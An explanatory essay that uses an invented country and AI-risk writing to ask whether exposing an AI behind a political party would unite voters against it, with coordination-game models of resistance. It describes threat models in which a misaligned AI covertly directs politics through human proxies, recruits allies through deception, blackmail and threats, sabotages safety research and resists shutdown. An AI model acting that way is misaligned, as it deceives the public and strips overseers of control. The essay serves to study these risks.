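# Would people unite against an AI found to be behind a political movement?

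## What the question is and the ideas it needs

Troubled democracies today are more likely to erode than to fall to a coup. Elected leaders gradually take power from courts, parliaments and the press, and opposition tends to stay scattered because no single act is a clear signal to resist. But some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence expect that people would put aside their other disagreements and unite in opposition if they learned that an AI system, rather than a human politician, had been directing the movement or institution that was gathering power. Nobody has seen this happen, so the evidence comes from similar cases.

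The example used throughout is invented. In a mid-sized democracy a new party, the Harbour Party, wins a general election. Its candidates include a former nurse, several mayors and a man who used to run a ferry company. Its donors are human, and it declares them all. In three years of government it shortens hospital waiting times and lowers electricity bills. It also changes how the country appoints judges, puts the electoral commission under a minister, and makes broadcasting licences depend on a test of "balance". Parliament passes every one of these laws and the courts uphold them. Then a former employee gives a newspaper several thousand pages of records, which show that an AI system planned and directed the whole effort, from the choice of candidates to the order in which the laws came before parliament. Nothing in the records amounts to a crime. Would the country unite against Harbour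 over this discovery, when it had not done so over the laws?

### Why a coup gives a signal and slow erosion does not

A military coup is sudden, open and illegal. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview on a podcast about AI risk, the researcher Tom Davidson describes the usual sequence, in which a general sends battalions to seize important buildings, threatens anyone likely to object, and declares victory over the radio. A citizen who hears the broadcast can assume that the rest of the country has heard it too. Gradual aggrandizement, in which someone in office gathers power step by step, mostly by legal or legal-looking means, has no comparable moment. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, the political scientist Nancy Bermeo (2016) calls it "executive aggrandizement". Elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one by one, and each change is made by some sort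 of vote or by the decree of a freely elected official. In *What is the Shadow on Democracy?*, the law professors Ginsburg and Huq (2017) concluded that this leaves "no necessary focal point" for resistance, which makes the gradual method easier for a would-be autocrat who can choose.

Turkey's 2010 referendum shows the difficulty. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) recounts how the government put twenty-six constitutional amendments to voters as one package. Most were uncontroversial democratic reforms, but several opened the way to packing the judiciary. Many voters who cared about democracy backed the package under the motto "Insufficient but Yes". According to Bermeo, it gave the president the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. It was understandable for voters to judge each amendment separately, since most of them were good.

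But the openness of a coup also helps the people carrying it out. In Davidson's account, the general's claim to have won becomes more credible as everyone notices that no one is really opposing him. People learn from a public event that it is time to decide, and they may decide to submit.

### Focal points and common knowledge

A focal point is a solution that people settle on without agreeing it beforehand, because each expects the others to pick it too. Thomas Schelling, the economist who introduced the idea, described its origin in an interview with Aaron Steelman, *Thomas Schelling*. He was driving across the United States with two college friends when one of the three got lost for a while in San Antonio. Afterwards each worked out separately where he would go if it happened again in another city, and that evening they found they had all chosen the main post office. The town hall and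 the main police station met their criteria just as well (one in every city, easy to ask for, on a public transport route). They chose the post office because all three had been collecting their letters from home at main post offices along the way. A focal point depends on what a particular group happens to share, so strangers might have gone to different buildings.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this with a class whose instructor is going to be late. Every student has heard this, but each may think that only she has. Then one of them says it aloud to the class. Nobody has learned anything new about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know, and that they know she knows.

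Collective political action needs both. A citizen who dislikes Harbour's judges law gains little by striking alone and may lose her job, so what she does depends on what she expects other people to do. Game theorists model this as a coordination game. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Why Authoritarians Fear Common Knowledge*, argues that dictators survive widespread discontent because people hide their opinions, and some of the discontented even suppose that everyone else is loyal. A demonstration in a public square changes this, because each protester sees the crowd and knows that the others see it too. The hope is that exposing the AI would have the same effect, and would also settle when to act and against whom.

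### What "an AI was behind it" can mean

The newspaper's headline about Harbour would be true under three quite different histories.

In one, a human used the AI as a tool. Harbour's leader, or a donor, wanted control of the state and had software work out how to get it. The AI's role is then roughly that of a clever campaign consultant, and whoever gave the instructions is to blame. Donald Trump's 2016 campaign used similar tools. According to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025), it openly scorned data-driven strategy while relying heavily on digital advertising and the data firm Cambridge Analytica, a fact the public learned only in retrospect.

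In another, humans knowingly followed an AI's lead. Harbour's leaders asked the system what the country needed, thought its answers better than their own, and did as it advised. Some people might do this openly. In 2022 a Danish artist collective founded the Synthetic Party and had an AI model generate its policy goals, though Schneier on Security calls it more of an art project than a popular movement. There is nothing to expose when followers are open about the AI's role, but if the leaders knew and the voters did not, the scandal is that humans deceived other humans.

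In the remaining history, an AI pursued its own aims through people who did not know they were dealing with one. The nurse and the mayors thought they were getting advice from a consulting firm. Such an AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers and the public did not intend and would not accept. This is the only history in which the adversary is not human, and the hope of a united response is mostly about this case. *The memetic cocoon threat model*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, describes a version in which AIs that cannot directly seize power build a broad base of human support, which may grow into a religious, political or social movement.

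The public would not learn at once which history was true. Records of an AI drafting a plan fit all three, and Harbour's leaders would have a strong motive to insist on the most ordinary one, that they had used software as every party does. To refute them, someone would have to show what the system was aiming at, which is much harder to tell from documents than what it did.

### The identity effect

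Suppose the records reach the newspaper as before, with the same candidates, laws, hospital queues and secrecy, and only the hidden planner differs. In one version the planner is a billionaire who lives in the capital, in another it is a foreign intelligence service, and in a third it is an AI. The identity effect is the part of people's reaction that is due to the planner being an AI, when its acts and their results are the same.

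R is the share of voters who would support removing the government once they knew who had planned everything. The identity effect measured against the billionaire is R(AI) − R(billionaire). If R were, purely for illustration, 40 percent for the billionaire, 58 percent for the foreign state and 60 percent for the AI, the effect would be 20 points against the billionaire but only 2 against the foreign state. Nearly all of what looked like hostility to a machine would then be hostility to an outsider. The size of the effect depends on the comparison, so a claim about it means little without a named human comparison. The effect can also be negative, if people mind the same conduct less when a machine is responsible.

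Much of the anger in the Harbour case would not be about the planner being an AI. Voters would be furious that the party had hidden its planner, as they would be about a hidden billionaire. People who had lost a case before a packed court would be angry about the court. Others would turn on the company that built the system because they dislike technology firms, and they would be just as hostile if the firm's human staff had written the plan. We can remove these causes by supposing that Harbour had announced its AI planner on the first day of the campaign, that the laws were harmless, and that a public university had built the system. The identity effect is whatever hostility remains beyond what a human planner would meet in the same position.

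Without being prejudiced, people can oppose an AI more than a human who did the same things. A voter might reason that a billionaire grows old and has to live in the country he runs, while an AI does neither, and so fear the AI's next ten years more even if the first three were identical under both. The definition covers this voter's reaction because it holds past acts and results equal but leaves people free to draw different conclusions about the future.

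People might unite without an identity effect, because anger at deception might be enough. But if people react only to the deception and harm, then finding an AI behind a party would be like any other political scandal, and past scandals about human backers would be the best guide to what would follow. An AI would be a special kind of focal point only if the identity effect is real and is large among the party's own voters.

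### From exposure to resistance

The hopeful view needs five things to happen in turn: discovery, common knowledge, a shared judgement across parties, joint action, and action in time.

Discovery means that someone finds out about the AI's role and can prove it. Harbour's laws are not evidence of that role, because human legislators passed them and could have thought of them. Nobody would find out without the employee, and her records could be forgeries, as the party would certainly claim.

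Publishing a finding is not enough to make it common knowledge. If half the country reads a report and the other half hears it dismissed as a smear, people on each side will be unsure what their neighbours believe. A government can also directly prevent common knowledge from forming, and Harbour already decides who may broadcast. Pinker notes that China's censors focus on removing posts that could coordinate action, such as protest notices, and tolerate a good deal of plain criticism.

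Opponents of slow democratic erosion usually fail because they don't reach a shared judgement about it. Somer and McCoy use the term "regime uncertainty" for disagreement over whether, and how soon, democracy is under threat. Even defenders of democracy split into those who want drastic measures now, those who think such measures premature, and those who see the danger but would fight it by ordinary means to avoid frightening the public. Better information may not bring people together. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reviews a formal model by the political scientist Milan Svolik in which voters dislike electoral manipulation and know it is happening. Those with extreme policy preferences tolerate it because it brings policy closer to what they want, so support for a manipulating leader rises as the electorate polarizes. For exposure to unite people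 against the AI, the movement's supporters would have to care more that an AI is behind it than that it is on their side.

People who agree that something is wrong must still agree on what to do. According to Somer and McCoy, Venezuela's opposition to Hugo Chávez denounced the 2004 recall referendum as fraudulent, then struggled to get its supporters to vote in local elections later that year. It boycotted the 2005 legislative elections at the last minute, then ran a single candidate for president in 2006. It lost every time, and Chávez's party gained complete control of the legislature.

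The same opposition united late, winning a legislative supermajority in 2015, about a decade and a half after Chávez first took office. Of the twenty-five countries that Somer and McCoy count as having backslid since 1990, four have recovered their original quality of democracy, and only Sri Lanka has kept it for more than five years. Bermeo is more optimistic, arguing that opponents can win back power as long as some electoral competition survives. Her argument depends on elections still deciding who governs, which might no longer be true if an AI had used its years in office to make itself hard to remove.

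If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, which seems generous, the whole chain would succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An identity effect would help most with the shared judgement and might help the news travel, but it would not help bring about the discovery.

### Two doubts

People might not unite against an AI that works through human proxies, who are people who speak or act for it in public, knowingly or not. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, another LessWrong post, imagines an AI that backs many proxies and puts more effort into those who make progress. (The post also reports a friend's reply that society adapts to new tricks and pushes back.) After the exposure, Harbour's voters would still know and like the nurse. She could say that she had no idea, that she believes in the programme regardless, and that her opponents are using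 a computer as an excuse to overturn an election. Resisting the AI would then mean resisting her and the people who voted for her. Exposing one party would also not reveal which other parties the same system was advising.

The other doubt is that voters may like the results. Harbour shortened the hospital queues, and some voters may learn the truth and still prefer to keep the queues short. In a model by Luo and Przeworski, which Grillo and colleagues also review, voters acquiesce without being fooled. They care about democracy only because it lets them replace bad leaders with better ones. When the leader in office is fairly close to their own preferences, or a good challenger is unlikely to appear, the chance to replace him is worth little to them, so they keep supporting him while he tilts elections in his favour. The model has no AI in it, and voters might value the power to remove a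 machine more highly than the power to remove a politician.

The two doubts can work together. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a LessWrong discussion, describes an AI that wins trust largely by succeeding visibly and being useful to decision-makers. In a scenario by Alex Kastner, the head of an AI company gains political power by persuasion instead of a coup and is well placed to take credit for the benefits the AI seems to bring, some real and some illusory. A voter who already thanks the nurse for her mother's operation may not care much that an AI drew up the plan.

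## Arguments from writers on AI risk, for and against

Writers on AI risk have mostly argued about AI systems overpowering humanity by force, a cruder event than Harbour's rise. But they disagree about the two questions that matter most for Harbour, which are whether nearly everyone would see the AI as a threat to themselves and whether the people already helping it would stop.

### A shared enemy

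The hopeful argument is a reply to a passage in Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, from his blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that humans keep building AI systems which, for some reason, work together to overthrow humanity. The AIs need not be smarter than people. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He considers the objection that we would notice warning signs and stop the takeover early. He also expects some warning signs, but he replies that civil wars and revolutions have them too, and people still go quickly from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance to coordinate and win.

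The rebels in that comparison stand for the AIs. Karnofsky writes in an appendix that a population ready to revolt mostly avoids isolated, doomed attacks and waits until it can band together. He expects hostile AIs to behave well until then for the same reason. A reader who replied on the Effective Altruism Forum applied the comparison to humans, arguing that people who saw a takeover coming would also start fighting. The reader added that people would have a stronger incentive to coordinate than the parties to a civil war, who have many competing interests, because a takeover would be bad for virtually everyone except the few who would welcome an apocalypse.

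The argument assumes that people will see the takeover coming while they can still stop it, that nearly everyone stands to lose from it, and that people who know they all stand to lose can act together quickly. The third assumption is more plausible here than in an ordinary revolution. Rebels have to agree on who will govern afterwards and who will get the land, and many revolutionary coalitions break up over those questions. Opponents of an AI takeover could leave them for later and agree only on switching off the AI. In Harbour's country, a conservative who liked the judges law and a trade unionist who hated it could both want the planner gone.

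The reader who made the argument did not rely on it heavily and conceded that humanity has a far from perfect record of coordinating on global problems.

Karnofsky accepts that common knowledge of the threat could be enough to stop the AIs, at least early on. If it became obvious to everyone that AIs were trying to defeat humanity, he writes, humans could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. But he expects the AIs to prevent this common knowledge from forming by setting up a headquarters on property that officially belonged to humans, which the authorities would find hard to detect. Outsiders might later see that the AIs there were gathering resources and doing some unethical things, but the full threat "could easily remain ambiguous". By the time it was clear, the headquarters might be strong enough that nobody wanted to attack it, as is true of many small countries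 today.

Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs would cooperate with each other, as *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* notes, but he doesn't assume the same of humans. If the AIs first have to work out how to coordinate, some may defect, which would give humans more time. The same applies to a hidden political movement, where a rival AI system, or the company that runs it, might have a good reason to expose Harbour's planner long before any employee did.

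### Whether the harm is plain enough

Karnofsky means a literal defeat, in which AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and he sets subtle manipulation aside. Nearly everyone would obviously lose from that. In Harbour's case, though, most voters have shorter queues and cheaper electricity after three years, and the people with an obvious grievance are some judges, broadcasters and opposition politicians. The harm to everyone would come from what the AI might do once nobody could remove it, which the leaked records don't describe.

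Two voters with the same interests could agree that permanent rule by a misaligned AI would be a catastrophe and still end up on opposite sides, because they disagree about how likely it is. Suppose they read the same newspaper, and one puts the chance that Harbour is leading there at 60 percent and the other at 3 percent. The first joins a general strike. The second opposes it, thinking the strike is the greater danger because it is certain to do damage and the catastrophe probably isn't coming.

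A decent reply is that a 3 percent chance matters a lot if the outcome is bad enough. If the second voter thinks permanent AI rule would be a thousand times worse than a few months of strikes and a fallen government, then a 3 percent chance of it outweighs the disruption thirty times over, provided the strike would work. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than that, though they have seen fires, and buying insurance doesn't require them to bring down a government they voted for.

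*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes a dispute of this kind in detail. A company called OpenBrain runs an AI, Agent-4, that secretly works against it. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research when another AI adds random noise to them, almost as if the unaltered system had been sabotaging that research. Probes of its internal activity, which the writers compare loosely to EEG scans of a brain, keep picking up thoughts of deception and takeover. Each finding could be a fluke, and the probes are known for false alarms. Researchers describe their worries in an internal memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times*.

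In the fictional scenario AI 2027, the public response is enormous after a leaked memo shows that an AI may be misaligned. Congress issues subpoenas, and many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them at summits to demand a pause. Twenty percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

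In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain keeps running Agent-4. The government forms an Oversight Committee with the company and tells the public that OpenBrain was out of control but is now properly supervised. Researchers worried about Agent-4 ask the committee to stop all internal use of it. Their colleagues answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The chief executive, pretending to be neutral, suggests more safety training and better monitoring, which would let the company continue at nearly full speed.

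From there the story has two endings. In one, the company establishes that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. In the other, which the writers drafted first because it seemed most plausible to them, the race goes on. The alarm fades as the economy booms and politics becomes friendlier, and people dismiss new warnings because they remember earlier AI scares that came to nothing.

In their scenario AI 2027, Kokotajlo, Alexander and their colleagues assume that exposure would cause a great deal of anger but no single demand. Some legislators want to stop AI because of job losses, others because of dangerous capabilities or misalignment. Four in five Americans still think something else is the country's biggest problem. Chinese and Russian bots help spread the backlash, which would give the company's defenders an easy way to dismiss it.

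The story is fiction, so its 20 percent figure is not evidence about real voters. It does show how exposing an AI could fail to produce resistance even after everyone had heard the news, because people might judge the news differently. Resistance is easier in one respect than in Harbour's case, because nobody has voted for Agent-4 and no party depends on it. It is harder in another, because the fear of losing to China gives even frightened officials a reason to carry on. A country that found an AI behind its governing party might not face that pressure unless it believed its neighbours had AIs of their own.

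In *AI 2027*, the AI is also exposed while a company can still switch it off. AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), drops that assumption. In this version, OpenBrain has two strong competitors only a month behind it, the American government acts competently, and Agent-4 resists.

### The people who would help

Karnofsky expects AIs to recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, and by sincerely telling people that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their friends better. These allies would rent servers and buy property. Threats might also win over political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs, and a government might make a deal with the AIs.

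Exposure would mainly drive away the recruits the AI had deceived, leaving it with those who were frightened or ambitious. A man who rented a warehouse to what he believed was an investment fund may well go to the police. Someone under blackmail might be relieved, or might keep quiet because the threat still stands. Someone who accepted a promise already knew about the AI and will stay as long as he expects it to win. A newspaper article would change his mind only if it made the AI less likely to win.

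*Slightly super persuasion will do* also argues that an AI would easily find recruits. It cites Hitler and Lenin to show that a person can get enough power to make a country build whatever he wants, and says an AI could do the same through human proxies. To the objection that such men were lucky, it replies that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opening, and that an AI can also wait. It argues that willing followers already exist, since religions have always gathered them, but admits that adults convert slowly and that most religious growth has come from births, conquest or official adoption. Its other evidence is "AI psychosis", in which people wreck their lives in the service of a chatbot's persona.

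The examples of dictators show that millions of people will follow a dangerous man, but they are little evidence of how people would react to an AI's exposure, because the dictators' followers already knew who was leading them. The chatbot cases are better evidence than they first appear, since these people know they are talking to a machine and serve it anyway. But the writer grants that they are probably more mentally ill than average, and they became attached through private conversation with the AI itself. A Harbour voter has become attached to a nurse and a shorter queue, and nobody can infer how strong that attachment would be from the chatbot users' attachment to an AI.

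A commenter on the same post describes a case that is more awkward for the hopeful view. The AI in it is likeable and not especially clever. Several talented people grow fond of it, come to trust one another through it, and start doing difficult political work on its behalf, such as winning over a politician who dislikes computers. The commenter says that the AI would serve as a focal point for people dissatisfied with the status quo. If so, publicity could help it. Everyone who was fed up with human politicians would learn at the same moment where to gather. (The same commenter has noticed that young professionals, the most useful recruits, seem rather resistant to falling for chatbots.)

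*The memetic cocoon threat model* describes a movement that might survive exposure because it hides so little. In its scenario, an AI speaks to its followers on three levels. The devout respond to the imagery and see the AI as close to a god. More reflective followers read the religion as a metaphor for a successful partnership between humans and the AI, and take prosperity as proof. A few at the top understand the message as "You can't win" and decide they may as well help. The writer suggests that 25 to 30 percent of the public switch to fanatical beliefs without much resistance, and the first supporters come from this group. Institutions then benefit from catering to them, and the upper classes follow because they are persuaded or see an advantage. If institutions realize what is happening, the AI can make its own survival serve their interests.

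News that an AI is in charge would barely affect such a movement. Its devout followers already know and love the movement for that reason, and the people at the top know the AI's real aims, which are worse. Only the followers in between could be shocked, and only by learning those aims. The movement is weakest at the top, among people who joined because they expected to be on the winning side. If they saw a large coalition forming against the AI, many would have no reason to stay. So the movement could survive a scandal and then collapse quickly after a lost election or a police mutiny.

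The writer marks the whole argument as very uncertain and supports the 25 to 30 percent figure only with a general appeal to history. If the figure were right, at least 70 percent of the public would be outside the movement, which is plenty to win an election if they vote together. In a country with several parties they might not, and a third of the vote is sometimes enough to govern.

One commenter on the post suggests shrinking the pool of potential recruits by promising to archive old models instead of deleting them. People who care what happens to AI systems for the systems' own sake would be early targets for recruitment. The promise might reassure them, and it would separate them from anyone who wants an AI in charge.

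Another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, written for April Fools' Day and described by its writer as half serious, disputes the "nearly everyone" premise. It divides human traitors into "rationalists", who share the AI's goal, and "believers", who care about the AI itself, whatever its goal. In the post's example, an AI that exists to make paperclips seizes a monopoly on nuclear weapons. The rationalists like paperclips and the world peace that comes with the monopoly. The believers congratulate the AI even though they prefer staples.

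Exposing an AI's role may not turn all its supporters against it. The truth can change the mind of someone who was deceived, but someone who already knows the AI's goal and supports it has no false belief about that goal to correct. One writer expects such supporters to become common, because an AI could be someone's companion from childhood. The evidence is thin. One example is Neuro-sama, an AI character with over 300,000 followers on the streaming site Twitch. But watching a character play games is very different from helping it against your own country, and the writer admits that nobody can estimate how many people would do that. The few cases in which people have actually taken an AI's side are better evidence than follower counts.

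Even if "nearly everyone" turned against the AI, that might not be enough. If Harbour's country has 10 million adults and 99 percent of them do, 100,000 people remain on its side. They can't win an election, but if they included the right engineers and police officers, they could keep a data centre open or warn the planner before a raid. The April Fools' writer thinks an AI in daily contact with billions of people would be good at finding the ones with that kind of access. An opposition that needs every guard at one building can't ignore even a 1 percent minority.

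### When refusal stops working

If the country did unite, and nine people in ten stopped work until the government resigned, the strike would be powerful today because governments need people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from the observation that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that could do all of that work would remove this constraint. A ruler could then withstand strikes and civil disobedience, and could even replace the loyal supporters who had helped him to power.

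Automating part of an army might be enough for a coup, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Forethought is particularly worried about loyal AI systems in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Harbour has already put its electoral commission under a minister. If the minister then replaces the staff with software, no staff will be left to refuse an order or call a journalist.

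Forethought's report is about humans who seize power with the help of AI, so its argument needs care when applied to an AI in charge. Its point about strikes still holds, because a strike fails against automated power stations whoever gives the orders. Its point about supporters helps the case that people would unite. If rulers with AI workers can discard their human allies, so can an AI, and no human could enforce the promise of better treatment that Karnofsky describes. The nurse and the mayors would therefore have a selfish reason to break with the planner while it still needed them. But they would have to believe that it meant to get rid of them, which returns us to the two voters with their 60 and 3 percent.

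Forethought also thinks people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI systems that are obviously misaligned. Early exposure could therefore scare off the human sponsors an AI needs at the start, even if the public paid no attention. Forethought warns that a coup with AI systems that hide their misalignment might succeed for a while, until the AIs take power for themselves.

Writers disagree about how long humans could hold back an AI by refusing to cooperate with it. Jack Clark (2026), in issue 462 of his AI newsletter *Import AI*, reports on an interview in the magazine *Asterisk* about "self-sustaining AI", meaning AI systems with enough factories, mines and robots to keep increasing their numbers without human labour. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the evaluation organisation METR, thinks it could exist within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent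 within twenty. If Lee is right, an AI that lost human cooperation would be in serious trouble for decades. On Cotra's view, refusing to cooperate could stop protecting people after two or three parliamentary terms.

An AI could become able to survive a general strike well before it could do without human labour altogether. To outlast a strike, a government has to keep the power on and its soldiers paid for some weeks, and it can import much of what it lacks. Building chips and robots without any human help is far harder. Once an AI could survive a strike, resistance would have to last for years, long after the first anger had worn off.

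A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* asks what an extremely persuasive AI would do with political power if it still needed people to run civilisation. Another replies that it would convince everyone that the problem of controlling AI had been solved, rush robots into use, and then take over. Harbour's voters would probably hear the robots described as an industrial policy that would bring jobs to the port towns.

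## The coordination problem as a game

Refusing to cooperate works only if enough people do it at the same time. The political scientist Barry Weingast models this condition as a game in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), which treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In his account, a ruler respects limits only if he would lose more than he gained by breaking them. Courts and constitutions help only to the extent that citizens will act together when a ruler ignores them.

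### One ruler and two groups

The game's three players are a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler moves first. He can leave both groups alone, take from both, or take from only one. Then each group decides whether to resist, without knowing what the other will do. A group that resists loses something by doing so, whether or not the resistance works, and it works only if both groups resist.

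The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui later ran a version of this game with real people and real money. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) describes a version in which a group loses 6 when the ruler robs it. The ruler gains only 3, because the robbery destroys half of what he takes. If he robs only one group, he gives 1 of his 3 to the other.

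Suppose he robs both. Each group would want to resist if it were sure the other would too, but neither wants to resist alone. There are then two equilibria, meaning combinations of choices in which neither group could do better by changing only its own choice. In one, both groups resist, and in the other, both submit. Which one occurs depends on what each group expects the other to do.

Suppose the ruler robs A and pays B. If B joins the resistance, it takes on the losses of resisting and also gives up the 1 it was paid. A group that cares only about its own payoff will never do that, and A knows this, so A submits too. The ruler gains 2, B gains 1 and A loses 6, which leaves the country as a whole 3 poorer. The ruler would gain more by robbing both groups, but his safety would then depend on their expectations, which could change suddenly. Once he has paid B, the groups won't resist even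 if they trust each other completely.

If the players meet only once, the game has three equilibria: the ruler robs both groups, only A, or only B. Nobody resists in any of them. Robbing no one is not an equilibrium, although it would leave the country richest, because the ruler always has one group he can safely rob.

Weingast argues that the players can overcome this problem if they meet repeatedly. B might help A this year if it expects A to return the favour, and a ruler who foresees this would leave both alone. His main historical case is England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s the Crown crushed the Whigs with the support of the Tories. James II then turned on the Tories too, and the two parties joined to replace him. Afterwards they listed the royal acts they would not accept in the Declaration of Rights. Weingast (2005) returns to the case in *The Constitutional Dilemma of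 Economic Liberty* to show that constitutions often come out of crises.

The Tories resisted once they had become victims themselves. Weingast also has a more impressive example, in which members of a favoured group turned on their own side before becoming its victims. In a passage quoted by the economics site Econlib, he argues that the American constitution survived its first decade partly because enough Federalist voters came to agree with Thomas Jefferson that their own party was using its powers illegitimately, and voted out President John Adams in 1800. Adams had other troubles, including a split in his party, so the election is not a clean test. But Harbour's voters would have to do roughly the same thing.

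### When resisting pays

A simpler version of the game, with invented numbers, illustrates what an exposed AI might change. Each group has 8. A group that goes along with the ruler gets a reward, s, but has a probability q of becoming his next victim and losing 6. A group that resists loses 1, and resistance works only if the other group joins, which happens with probability r.

Take a group that goes along. It keeps its 8, collects s, and faces a chance q of losing 6, so it can expect

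8 + s − 6q.

A group that resists pays 1 and gives up s. With probability r the other group joins, the ruler falls, and the group is left with 7. Otherwise he survives and it can expect 7 − 6q. Averaging the two outcomes gives

7 − 6q(1 − r).

Resisting is better when 7 − 6q(1 − r) is greater than 8 + s − 6q. Cancelling the terms common to both sides leaves

6qr > 1 + s.

The left side is the loss a group can expect to avoid by resisting, which is 6 multiplied by the chance that the group would otherwise suffer the loss and by the chance that resistance succeeds. The right side is what the group gives up by resisting, which is its effort plus the forgone reward.

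Suppose a human politician gathers power step by step. Most people think they are unlikely to be next and doubt that others would join them, so let q be 0.2, r be 0.4 and s be 0. Then 6qr is 0.48, which is less than 1, and nobody resists. Now suppose that an exposed AI frightens people and makes each group more confident that the other would join it, so that q and r are both 0.6. Then 6qr is 2.16 and people resist. Finally, suppose that people are still just as frightened of the AI, but its popular human proxies lower r to 0.4 and its good results raise s to 1. Then 6qr falls to 1.44, the threshold for resisting rises to 2, and nobody resists.

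Two further cases, in which the AI has only the proxies or only the good results, show how much each contributes.

| Case | q | r | s | Saving (6qr) | Price (1 + s) | Resist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human aggrandizer | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.48 | 1 | No |
| Exposed AI | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.16 | 1 | Yes |
| Exposed AI with proxies | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.44 | 1 | Yes |
| Exposed AI with good results | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.16 | 2 | Yes, barely |
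| Exposed AI with proxies and good results | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.44 | 2 | No |

With these numbers, proxies and good results together would save the AI, but neither would be enough alone. Harbour has both, with the nurse as a proxy and shorter queues as a good result.

People who disagree about whether a country would unite against an AI can accept the formula and disagree only about the values of its variables. On the hopeful view, learning that the planner is an AI raises q, because nobody knows what goals an AI will pursue next, and raises r, because each group expects the other to be just as alarmed. The doubts about the nurse and the hospital queues correspond to a lower r and a higher s.

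Fear matters more than trust in these examples. In the human politician's case, raising only q to 0.6 makes the saving 1.44, which is enough for resistance, while raising only r to 0.6 makes it 0.72, which is not. If q is below one sixth, nobody resists even when each group is certain that the other will join, because the loss they would avoid is smaller than the effort. So exposure would not be enough for resistance if it made everyone feel part of one human side without making them expect any harm.

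Cason and Mui found they needed an exception to explain how people behave. Some players dislike the ruler's gains so much that they will resist even when it lowers their own payoff, provided they think the victim will too. These players have a negative s in the formula, because going along feels like a loss. A voter who found it degrading to take orders from a machine might have an s of −0.5. With q at 0.2 and r at 0.6 she would resist, since 0.72 is more than 0.5, even if she feared the AI no more than any politician.

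The term s covers only what a voter would lose by resisting. An operation that a Harbour voter has already had doesn't count, since no new government can take it back. Next year's shorter queue counts only if she thinks the opposition would let the queues grow again. Opponents could lower s by promising to keep the hospital reforms, though that might be hard after three years of denouncing everything Harbour did.

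### Punishing those who resist

The formula assumes that a group that resists and fails is in no more danger than before, but real rulers tend to remember who resisted. Cason and Mui point out that when players meet repeatedly, the ruler can also learn from the past. He can rob A for as long as B stays quiet, and if B ever resists, he can make B the victim instead. B may then want him gone and still do nothing, because A might not resist too.

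In every repeated version of Cason and Mui's 2012 experiment, people playing the ruler targeted favoured players who had resisted. They robbed and bribed less often than in the one-shot game, but still at least half the time, so Weingast's remedy helped much less than hoped.

To add this effect to the formula, suppose that a group that resists and fails is certain to be the next victim. Resisting is then worth 1 + 6r, while going along is still worth 8 + s − 6q. With the exposed AI's q of 0.6 and no rewards, a group now needs a 57 percent chance that the other will join for resisting to be worthwhile, up from 28 percent. An AI that could search everyone's messages might be very good at finding out who had resisted, but some human secret police are also very good at this.

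In one version of the experiment, Cason and Mui shuffled the players' labels each round so that the ruler could not tell which of them had resisted before. Favoured players then resisted significantly more often. A secret ballot protects voters in the same way. A Harbour supporter who changes her vote in private risks far less than one who joins a strike. This is a reason to expect opposition to an exposed AI to appear at the polls before it appears in the streets, provided the electoral commission still counts votes honestly.

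Talking also helped, even when nothing bound the players to keep their word. Cason and Mui let the two subjects privately signal to each other whether they meant to resist. The favoured player's signal mattered most, since the victim was already expected to want to resist. These stated intentions helped people coordinate more than the record of past resistance did. *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) reports that successful joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 percent when players could send freer messages instead of restricted ones.

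*Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found the same rates of robbery and resistance whether groups or individuals made the decisions. This matters because the players in Weingast's game are whole groups, which one might expect to calculate more coldly than individuals. These experiments were small games for modest sums, and the ruler was always human. They are decent evidence that a favoured group's public statements matter, but they don't show how that group would feel about a machine.

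### A secret that many people know

The probability r is a belief about other people, who are making the same calculation. If each group is sure that the other will stay at home, r is 0 and both are right to stay at home. If each is sure that the other will come out, r is 1, and both come out whenever 6q is more than 1 + s. The payoffs alone don't determine which of these happens, but focal points can.

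Schelling thought that some lines attract agreement because they are simple. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he argued that enemies who cannot talk to each other can still both keep to a ban on poison gas, while a rule allowing some gas raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances. Gradual aggrandizement raises the same kind of question, since nobody can say how many judges are too many. "No AI may run the government" is a simpler line, and that is the best theoretical reason to think that exposing an AI could succeed where complaints about Harbour's laws failed.

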